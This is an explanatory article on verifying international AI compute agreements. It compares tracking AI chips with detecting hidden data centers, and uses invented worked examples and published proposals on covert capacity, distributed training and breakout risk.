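# Tracking AI chips or finding data centers: which one compute verification depends on

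## What compute verification has to establish

In compute verification, one party checks that another party's use of AI computing capacity follows agreed rules. The checker may be a government supervising its own companies, a state watching a rival, or an international agency. Some rules would cap the computing used to train a model. Others would require safety tests before a company releases a large model, or keep the best processors out of certain countries. As of December 2026, no AI treaty with this kind of verification is in force, though researchers have worked out in some detail how one might operate. The United States already polices exports of AI chips.

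A verifier can do the job either by tracking every chip from factory to scrap or by finding the buildings where chips run.

### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing huge amounts of data through it. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of those multiplications at once. Most AI chips end up in data centers, buildings that supply computers with power, cooling and network links.

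A cluster is a pool of AI chips under one controller, whereas a data center is a facility. One data center can house several clusters, and one cluster can extend over several data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the RAND research institute, counts any pool with the power of thousands of high-end chips as a "large-scale" cluster, even if its owner has scattered the chips over many places. This is the right definition for a verifier because the danger lies in how much computing power one actor controls. It also means that a hidden cluster may not be in a single building that a verifier could find.

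### Measuring computing capacity

Chips differ in speed, so counting them is a poor way to measure computing capacity. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of an H100, a data center chip Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia's older A100 does arithmetic at roughly a third of that speed, so 3,000 A100s equal a little under 1,000 H100e. The unit is crude because chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in other ways. The later H200 matches the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but it has more and faster memory, so it provides more than one H100e of capacity for running large models.

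H100e measures how much hardware someone has. The work that hardware does is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Calculating this total from the amount of hardware also requires the running time and the utilization, which is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. For a big training run, 40% is a reasonable utilization figure, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

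An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. For a cluster of 100,000 of them at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Such a cluster therefore completes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The same run takes about 290 days with 10,000 chips and nearly eight years with 1,000. A covert project can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point, since a model that takes nearly eight years to train is unlikely to be near the frontier when it is finished.

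Baker and colleagues set their threshold for large-scale use at what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators have set similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 put its presumption of "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law of 2025 on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) used 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues avoid a fixed number because chips improve, and what is now industrial hardware may later be consumer hardware.

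### Why the rules refer to computing at all

What governments mostly care about is what a model can do and how people use it. A rule against dangerous models would express that concern directly, but someone would have to look inside a rival's model and prove to others what it contains. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is not up to this, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. The brief turns to computing instead, for five reasons:

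1. Frontier AI needs it in great quantity. The computing behind frontier training runs roughly doubled every six months over a decade.
2. It takes up physical space and resources, so outsiders can detect it.
3. A supplier can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms copy freely.
4. It lends itself to measurement.
5. Few companies control it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

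The second reason supports looking for buildings. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts at full load before any cooling, and an installation of that size is hard to disguise as an office. The fifth reason supports counting chips, because a verifier who monitors a handful of factories sees nearly all the chips produced. Advocates of computing-based rules tend to give both reasons together, as the brief does, but either can fail without the other. If a state built its own chip factory, counting chips would become less reliable, but a large data center would still be hard to hide. If it split its chips among many small sites, the sites would be harder to find, but the chips could still be counted as they left the factory.

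Baker and colleagues considered whether a verifier could track electricity or algorithms instead of chips. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would require intrusive monitoring of much of an economy. Algorithms and data leave almost no physical footprint. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from a large group of researchers centered on Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues also settle on chips, as the one essential input that is a physical object.

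Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a limit that was strict when the parties signed it becomes loose. Baker and colleagues concede that no regime can hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the newest and largest systems, so that societies have time to prepare defenses before the same abilities spread. They also leave small-scale use out of scope, though they acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous without large-scale deployment. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will learn to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, small sites will matter as much as large ones.

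### Three things to check

The division of the task by Baker and colleagues begins with declarations. Owners and users of large clusters report, in confidence, what they have and what they do with it. Whatever they report is declared, and whatever they leave out is undeclared. The verifier then has to establish three things:

1. Declared uses comply with the rules. This has two parts, since a developer might lie about what it ran, or might report honestly something that breaks the rules.
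2. Known clusters have no undeclared uses.
3. No hidden clusters exist.

These three claims cover every case, because any large-scale use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared, and an undeclared use must run either on hardware the verifier knows about or on hardware it does not. If all three hold, every large-scale use complies, unless a state splits undeclared work between known and unknown hardware. Suppose the verifier ignores anything below 5,000 chips. A state could run unreported work on 3,000 chips in a declared cluster and on 3,000 more in a hidden warehouse, and pass both checks with 6,000 chips in breach. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower, for example at half the overall threshold.

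Chip accounting here means keeping a checked record of how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. (Baker and colleagues use the similar phrase "compute accounting" to mean matching computing use against declared activities.) Facility detection means searching for undeclared data centers through imagery, power, heat, supplier records or informants. The two methods differ greatly in how much they help establish the three claims.

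Neither tracking chips nor finding data centers helps much with the first claim. A chip can sit in its registered rack in a known data center and still be used to train a forbidden model. Detecting this requires methods for checking what known chips compute, such as devices that tap the traffic between chips.

The second claim also depends mainly on such methods, but here they need a total chip count, which chip accounting supplies. If a company has 100,000 H100s and its declared work accounts for 70,000 of them, the verifier knows to ask about the other 30,000. If the company really has 130,000 but the record says 100,000, the declared work can match the record while 30,000 chips do something else. Facility detection contributes little because the verifier already has the address.

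Both methods bear on the third claim, which Baker and colleagues divide further. A hidden cluster may consist of undeclared racks inside a declared data center, or it may be at a separate site. A search for unknown buildings cannot find the undeclared racks, so the verifier needs an inspection or a chip record. Both methods apply to a separate site. Facility detection looks for the site itself and needs no list of chips. Chip accounting works by elimination, because if every chip is at a declared address, none are left to fill a secret building. One of the working paper's examples of a verification method is a form of chip accounting, in which chips are inspected to confirm that their owners have not moved them to undeclared data centers.

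The working paper treats neither chip tracking nor the search for data centers as indispensable. It requires owners to declare their clusters, and a registry of individual chips is an optional way to make checking easier. It lists satellite images among the "less robust" supplements, but that low ranking does not cover every way of finding sites. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could each expose a secret building, and the paper counts them as full verification methods.

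### Which rules are in view

Three kinds of rule come up in what follows, and they give the verifier very different powers.

Export controls are the kind already in force. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, without China's consent or any right to inspect Chinese sites. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license, and that there were few Chinese orders for it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same month, the US Commerce Department extended the controls to remote access, or renting computing time over a network. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant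 to close a route around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a rule that covers both chips and buildings. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need one too, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. The government says it added those five countries because of the risk of diversion, the movement of a recorded chip to a user or place that the record does not show. Remote access is a separate problem because a rented chip stays at its recorded address, so even a perfect record of locations would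 not reveal who is using it.

Domestic licensing would put the verifier in a much stronger position, since a government can inspect premises and demand documents on its own territory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposal in which developers would notify their government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing would confirm the notice before giving access. This could later grow into a licensing system. The scheme suits rented computing, but a developer that owns its chips has no provider to confirm the notice, so the government would have to learn about those chips some other way.

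The third kind, a treaty between the United States and China, is the hardest to verify and does not exist. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Diplomacy is further behind. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". Bessent said the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The account AsiaOne carried mentions no way to verify this, and counting chips would hardly provide one, since the same chips can run a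 system with or without a human in charge. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A binding international treaty on AI exists on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). But the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on computing, so it gives no reason to count chips or search for data centers.

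Under any of the three kinds of rule, a verifier with limited money and goodwill has to decide how much of each to devote to tracking chips and how much to finding data centers. The elimination argument suggests that with complete chip tracking, the verifier might not need to look for buildings. A secret data center needs chips, and if the record lists every chip and every chip is where the record says it is, none are left for a secret site.

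## What it means for one layer to be binding

Any real record will be missing some chips. How the verifier should divide its effort then depends partly on which layer of verification is binding, meaning the one that sets the limit on how much covert computing is possible.

In mathematics, a constraint is binding if relaxing it would change the result. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as "a binding constraint" on how fast companies add AI computing capacity. If that is right, more chips would speed the companies up, but more buildings mostly would not. A covert project faces similar constraints because it needs chips that the verifier does not know about and somewhere to run them unnoticed.

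### Hidden chips, hidden sites and the smaller of the two

Unaccounted compute, or U, is the stock of chips that exist but are missing from the verifier's record, measured in H100e:

U = chips hidden at the baseline + chips diverted later + undeclared production − chips worn out

The baseline is the first full count of existing chips, which the parties make when an agreement starts. Any chip a state leaves out of that count is hidden at the baseline, whether it was bought legally or smuggled in. A company that reports working chips as scrapped but keeps them counts as diverting them. Undeclared production covers chips from factories the verifier does not monitor. The subtraction applies only to chips that were missing from the record, since a declared chip that burns out was never part of U. If the verifier finds hidden chips, they go onto the record and U falls.

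F is the amount of compute, also measured in H100e, that undeclared sites can host without the verifier finding them. Hosting takes power, cooling, network links and repairs as well as floor space. F also depends on how much risk of discovery the evader will accept. A state that will accept a 30% chance can use more and larger sites than one that will accept only 5%, so a figure for F means little without a stated level of risk.

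Covert capacity is the smaller of U and F, because covert computing needs both hidden chips and a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart (2024) express the same idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, writing that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips "if they have the chips to begin with". Facility detection normally binds if F is smaller, and chip accounting normally binds if U is smaller.

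In an invented example, a state hid 250,000 H100e at the baseline. It has since diverted 120,000, secretly produced 60,000 and lost 30,000 to wear, so U is 400,000. It can host 150,000 H100e at undeclared sites with a risk it accepts. The table shows how its covert capacity changes with U and F.

| Invented case | U (H100e) | F (H100e) | Covert capacity (H100e) | Binding layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
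| Starting point | 400,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | Facility detection |
| Better accounting halves U | 200,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | Facility detection |
| Dispersion raises F | 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | Chip accounting |
| Dispersion after U has halved | 200,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 | Chip accounting |

Halving U at the starting point does not reduce covert capacity, because the state still has more hidden chips than places to run them. Chip accounting would have to remove more than 250,000 H100e before covert capacity fell at all, whereas a better search for data centers would lower it immediately.

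Dispersion means splitting the chips among many small sites that are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, sharing a training run that needs 100,000. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, they argue, a state set on breaking an agreement could afford it. If dispersion raises F to 600,000, the state has room for every chip it has hidden, so halving U halves its covert capacity. This is true even if the verifier halved U before the dispersion, when doing so had no effect on that capacity.

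Knowing which layer binds today does not settle where to spend money. Suppose the parties want to bring covert capacity below 10,000 H100e. They need to get only F or U below that level, which takes a 93% cut in F or a 97.5% cut in U from the starting point. Facility detection binds, but if small sites are nearly impossible to find, the larger cut in U may be easier to achieve.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also warn against putting all the effort into the layer that decides the outcome, since progress there may be harder than elsewhere. But they use "binding constraint" to mean the part of verification that becomes unworkable first as an agreement covers smaller amounts of compute, which they conclude is the detection of hidden capacity. Under the minimum rule, a site search that finds almost nothing makes F very large, so U sets the limit and chip accounting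 binds instead. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same logic when they treat the chips that production figures leave unexplained, on the order of a million, as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

### Which layer raises the alarm

A layer can also be binding in an evidential sense, meaning that it is the layer most likely to produce evidence of a violation. This layer may differ from the one that is binding in the capacity sense.

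The evidential sense matters because a state deciding whether to cheat cares about getting caught as well as how much it could compute. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on monitoring AI workloads, borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary wants to cheat without anyone noticing, and the deterrent is the chance of detection multiplied by how much it would lose if caught. At the starting point of the invented example, a modest improvement in chip accounting would not lower covert capacity, but a discrepancy in the sales records could still expose the project.

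Suppose that chip accounting misses a violation of a certain size 30% of the time and a site search misses it 60% of the time (these figures are invented too). If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both miss is:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

The verifier then catches 82% of violations and misses 18%. But if the site search also misses every violation that chip accounting misses, the verifier misses 30%, and the search adds nothing. The share missed cannot exceed 30%, because chip accounting catches the other 70% by itself.

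The search's value therefore depends on how well it finds the violations that got past the accounts, and its average performance can be a poor guide to that. Suppose better satellites cut the search's miss rate from 60% to 40%. The share of violations that both methods miss drops from 18% to 12% if their failures are independent, but stays at 30% if their failures overlap as much as possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a combination of methods to Swiss cheese, with the strengths of one covering the weaknesses of another, but the comparison holds only if the methods have different weaknesses.

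When one state controls both the records and the sites, chip tracking and data center detection tend to fail together. A private smuggler has to deceive the exporter and customs, and separately hide a building from local officials. But a government directs the offices that keep import records, factory returns, electricity data and building permits, and it decides where inspectors may go. It can therefore falsify the chip record and shield the site with a single decision to cheat.

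An average can conceal this. Suppose a government is responsible for one in four violations, and each method misses 90% of them. Of the other violations, chip accounting misses 10% and the site search misses 50%. The overall miss rates are still 30% and 60%, and the methods still fail independently within each group. But 24% of all violations, and 81% of the government's violations, escape both methods.

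Evidence from outside the state's control, such as a foreign chipmaker's sales ledger or a satellite photograph, makes the failures less likely to coincide. Avoiding one method can also increase exposure to another, which would bring the joint figure below 18%. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose staff could reveal the project.

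They also point out that an evader picks the easiest way to cheat, so a regime's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance on the route where detection is least likely. Chip accounting and site searches reinforce each other mainly in detecting secret sites. If the verifier would catch 82% of secret sites but only 50% of forbidden work on declared chips, a sensible evader would use the declared chips, and the overall chance of detection would be 50%.

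### Hard cases for the definition

Hidden chips stored in a warehouse without power count towards U, but they add nothing to covert capacity until the state has a hidden site to run them in. A verifier should still worry about them, because the state might leave the agreement. It would then no longer need to hide, so F would stop mattering, and it could install all 400,000 H100e from the invented example in any building with enough electricity.

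The time a state needs to do this is its "breakout time". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, states may have to switch chips off until monitoring matures, and destroying chips lengthens breakout time. Switched-off declared chips are not part of U, because the verifier knows about them, but they are as useful as hidden chips after a breakout. Covert capacity measures what a state can do while it still pretends to comply.

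The reverse case is a powered building with no AI chips. It may add to F, but by itself it adds nothing to covert capacity. It can also waste the verifier's time by looking like a violation from outside. According to Scher and Thiergart, over 80% of data center power in 2024 was used for non-AI work, so a search for suspicious buildings would turn up many innocent ones. An empty hall with a large power supply is more worrying if the same state has a high U, because the chips may be headed there.

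Suspected sites that nobody can confirm are harder to classify. Suppose satellite images show a building with unexplained cooling equipment, and the state calls it a military site and refuses entry. If suspicion alone counts as finding a site, F is small, yet model training may continue there. For measuring capacity, it is better to count a site as found only when the discovery leads someone to stop the computing there, which makes F depend on politics as well as sensors.

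Baker and colleagues describe these responses to ambiguous evidence: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of declared clusters, and partial penalties. They also note that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The shutdown would do little about the suspect building, because it applies to clusters the verifier already knows about. Penalties and the presumption of guilt do more to reduce F, because the state faces consequences even if the alarm is unproven.

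### What the minimum rule leaves out

Comparing U with F is a shortcut that can mislead when something other than the risk of discovery keeps F low. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run on 100,000 H100e on the seabed. It finds power and cooling manageable, and identifies hands-on maintenance of the network between the chips as the "binding constraint". When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A technician can reseat a faulty connector on land, but not inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

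A layer is binding if improving it would lower covert capacity. Suppose a state could hide 150,000 H100e underwater but keep only 40,000 running. F is then 40,000, well below U, but a somewhat better search would not reduce F because maintenance sets the limit.

The rule also covers only some of the ways to cheat. F does not limit chips in undeclared racks inside a declared data center. If declared data centers had room for another 50,000 H100e in such racks, the limit in the invented example would rise from 150,000 to 200,000. The calculation also leaves out forbidden work on recorded chips, since those chips are not part of U.

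U and F also change, because the evader responds to whichever is smaller. A state with room for 150,000 H100e has little reason to acquire 400,000 unless it expects to break out. It would do better to spend the money on concealment. This brings U and F closer together, and when they are equal, an improvement in either layer lowers covert capacity.

The most serious limitation is that nobody knows U or F precisely. Smuggling is only one source of unaccounted chips. For China alone, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through 2025. With ranges that wide, a verifier can at best give a probability that one layer or the other binds.

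Suppose that in the invented example U is equally likely to be 100,000 or 700,000 and F is equally likely to be 50,000 or 250,000, independently. Chip accounting then binds in one of the four combinations, when U is 100,000 and F is 250,000, even though the averages are still 400,000 and 150,000 and would alone suggest that only facility detection matters. Average covert capacity is 112,500 H100e. Halving F would reduce that average to about 69,000, while halving U would reduce it to 100,000, so searching for sites still helps more, but work on the chip record now helps too.

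## The argument for tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into chip accounting. They wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. They therefore have in mind a strict agreement and a state determined to break it. In an appendix called "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", they give three reasons:

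1. The data centers that matter may be too small to find reliably. If a developer can split a training run among many sites, even a cluster of 5,000 chips is a concern, and a state could probably hide one.
2. Chips are closer to what the agreement regulates. Most data centers do no AI work, and some are secret for other reasons. An inspector who gets inside will look for AI chips anyway.
3. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, since AI chips depend on fewer than 20 fabs (chip factories).

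MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report repeats the advice and adds that a verifier who watches only large data centers gives cheats a reason to use small ones.

If small sites are nearly impossible to find, verification depends on chip accounting, and a narrow supply chain would help the parties keep U small. The point about what the agreement regulates concerns cost and intrusion, so it would favor chip accounting even if both methods caught the same number of violations.

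### Training one model at many sites

Scher and Thiergart worry about small sites mainly because of distributed training, in which separate groups of chips train one model together. This is difficult because the groups have to communicate. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. After every batch, the sites exchange the changes they computed from their data and update all the copies before starting the next batch. Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself, so chips sit idle if the links between sites are slow.

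Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes an extreme example of training a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the run would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

Developers can get around this with faster links or less frequent exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two groups that might train this way: big cloud companies that join distant clusters, and communities that pool hardware over the internet.

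AI companies can afford fast links between data centers. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network connecting the company's Fairwater AI data centers. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager calls the connected data centers "a network of sites supporting that one job". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a much larger training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would share 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and each link would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $240 billion for the buildings and servers.

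None of this helps a state hide its data centers, because even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, 50 times as much as a cluster of 5,000 H100s. Companies also prefer to build in one place if they can get the power. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta trained its recent Muse Wonder models in linked buildings in New Albany, Ohio, the first phase of a cluster that now has hundreds of thousands of chips.

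To train a model together, small sites with ordinary connections have to communicate less than chips in a single data center do. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, which lets each site train alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates with the others. This cuts traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss in quality, and later methods also compress the messages.

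Several groups have trained models this way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a run over ordinary internet links and compares it with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a test at Google. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained mostly on contributors' consumer hardware.

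| Run | Parameters | Hardware and links | Reported efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s, internet | Chips computing 82% of the time | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least 8 Nvidia B200s, internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time | Lidin and colleagues |
| Google's test | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization | Douillard |
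| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over 40 days, internet | 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster | Avraham and colleagues |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The 94.5% for Covenant-72B is the share of time its chips spent computing, not how much the model learned from each operation. Comparisons with centrally trained models are more informative. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, a common-sense test (80.6% against 84.3%). Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks after training with the new method and 64.4% after conventional training.

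Training runs over the internet still use far less computing than frontier runs. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). That is about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models. Internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thinks the technique could work at frontier scale but doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough chips this decade.

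This is less reassuring about a state than about volunteers, because a state with 100,000 hidden chips already has the hardware that volunteers lack and doesn't have to coordinate thousands of strangers who may leave or cheat. It would still lose some efficiency, because copies of a model drift apart when they train separately. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, training at eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

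Extending that trend to 20 sites gives a slowdown factor of about 1.8, considerably worse than the 30% extra cost that Scher and Thiergart suggested. But that would hardly stop a determined state, since a 10²⁶ FLOP training run that takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days in one cluster would take about 52 days across 20 sites. This estimate is an extrapolation, because no run in the table comes near that size.

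In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled a developer who spreads training over clusters below the reporting thresholds. Rahman found that this is feasible but becomes less efficient as the scale grows. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, considers frontier-scale data centers impossible to hide. The paper's countermeasures include chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a registration rule that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

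The claim about small sites also draws support from reinforcement learning, which follows the first, heaviest phase of training and improves a model by trial and error. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which separate machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 gathered attempts from more than 800 machines, and generating them took four times as much computing as updating the model.

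Technical progress also makes smaller sites matter. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. This helps a state that wants one particular dangerous ability more than one that wants to keep up with rivals whose training runs grow fivefold a year. A network of small hidden sites remains unproven as a way to keep up.

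### Inspecting chips or inspecting buildings

An agreement could require states to declare every data center above, say, 5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart object that this would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, most without AI chips and some running a government's classified networks. To support the claim that most lack AI chips, they cite a 2024 figure that over 80% of data center power went to non-AI work.

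That figure is now out of date. By a rough calculation, AI's share had risen to about a third by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI chips had a total power capacity of around 10 gigawatts at the end of 2024. If that was a fifth of all data center power, other work took about 40 gigawatts. A year later, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100e. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, the rate implied by 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, they would draw about 19 gigawatts. The calculation assumes that other work stayed at 40 gigawatts and that every chip runs at full load, and it leaves other companies' chips out of the 2024 figure, so the true share could be quite different.

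A larger AI share weakens the objection only partly, because the number of inspections depends on how many buildings there are, not how much power they use. The largest AI data centers in late 2025 had about 300,000 H100e each, so about 50 sites of that size could have held every AI chip in the world. About 500 data centers already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023. AI chips are spread over many more than 50 sites, but a rule requiring inspection of every building above 5 megawatts would still send inspectors to many buildings with no AI chips.

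Secrecy is a harder problem, and chip tracking only partly avoids it. MIRI describes two ways to locate chips. Inspectors can visit data centers and count the chips, which could start almost immediately, or the chips can report their location remotely, which would require better protection against tampering than current chips have. Until chips have that protection, inspectors who track them still have to enter data centers. If a defense ministry puts AI chips in a classified building, inspectors need access to that building whether verification relies on tracking chips or finding data centers. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities for this reason.

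Chip tracking shortens the list of buildings to inspect, since a classified site without AI chips can stay closed to inspectors. But the verifier needs more than the state's assurance that the site has none. The alternative is to account for the chips at other sites, which works only if the chip record is nearly complete.

### How complete the record has to be

A narrow supply chain makes it easier to count new chips, but it does not help locate chips that left the factory before monitoring began. Some of those are easy to trace through sales records. A state may have hidden others, which inspecting fabs will not reveal.

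The worry about small sites makes this gap more serious. If 20 clusters of 5,000 H100s are dangerous together, then so is a shortfall of 100,000 H100e in the record, or 0.6% of the 15.7 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025. A record that covered 99% of that capacity would miss 157,000 H100e, more than enough for all 20 clusters. Even the lowest estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by then, 290,000 H100e, is nearly three times the 100,000 in those clusters. China would have to declare those chips, or a verifier would have to find them, before elimination could work.

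These three reasons support concentrating effort on chip accounting, but they do not show that it is sufficient. Even if verification depends on chip accounting, it can fail if a state has hidden more chips than the parties can tolerate. The argument must also show that verifiers can reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to a tolerable level, and a narrow supply chain supports that claim only for future production.

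Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement would benefit from monitoring both data center construction and the movement of chips from production onward, and that tracking chips is probably the more useful of the two. They think monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where the verifier's opponents are less determined.

### Why other proposals keep both

Most of the detailed proposals include both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, and six of those seven also include satellite surveillance. The six include the 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, and the reports by Scher and Thiergart, by Harack and colleagues, and by Baker and colleagues. The last two also include human intelligence and interviews, which might reveal a site too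 small for satellites to detect.

The best reason to search for data centers separately is that the search can reveal mistakes in the chip record. Suppose a state hid 100,000 H100e before the first count. Inspectors could then find every registered chip in place each month, and nothing in the record would suggest that others existed. Finding an undeclared building full of AI chips would prove the record wrong, and the chips' serial numbers might show where the error began.

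A record of chips would also help inspectors who search for data centers. Rahman points out that an inspector who finds one small cluster may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run. If an agreement requires states to register every AI chip, the inspector does not have to prove this, because an unregistered chip is itself a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper comes closest to a reply to Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly judge that a verifier can follow each new chip from the fab to a monitored data center, because a handful of companies control production. This works for small quantities as well as large ones, although diverting a few chips in transit is easier than diverting many. They argue that if this tracking succeeds, the search for hidden capacity is necessary only when the agreement starts, because no new chips can reach hidden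 sites afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart also agree with Koopmanschap and Barten that small sites are hard to find. Scher and Thiergart see this as a reason to track chips instead, while Koopmanschap and Barten see it as a reason to work harder on detection, which they say existing proposals have neglected. The disagreement is largely about which chips one has in mind. Tracking is the better approach for a chip that leaves a monitored fab next year, because it can be recorded before anyone has a chance to hide it. If a state bought a chip five years ago and never declared it, a sales record may show that the chip exists, but someone still has to find it.

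Small hidden sites may also be only part of a covert project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a likely situation under an agreement in which inspectors know of nearly all the large clusters, but violators might have small secret data centers. Violators would still prefer to use the monitored clusters, because they have most of the computing power. A state might therefore do the most suspicious-looking work on hidden chips and disguise the rest as permitted work on registered chips. Neither tracking chips nor finding data centers would expose the disguised work.

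## Nuclear safeguards: declared material and undeclared facilities

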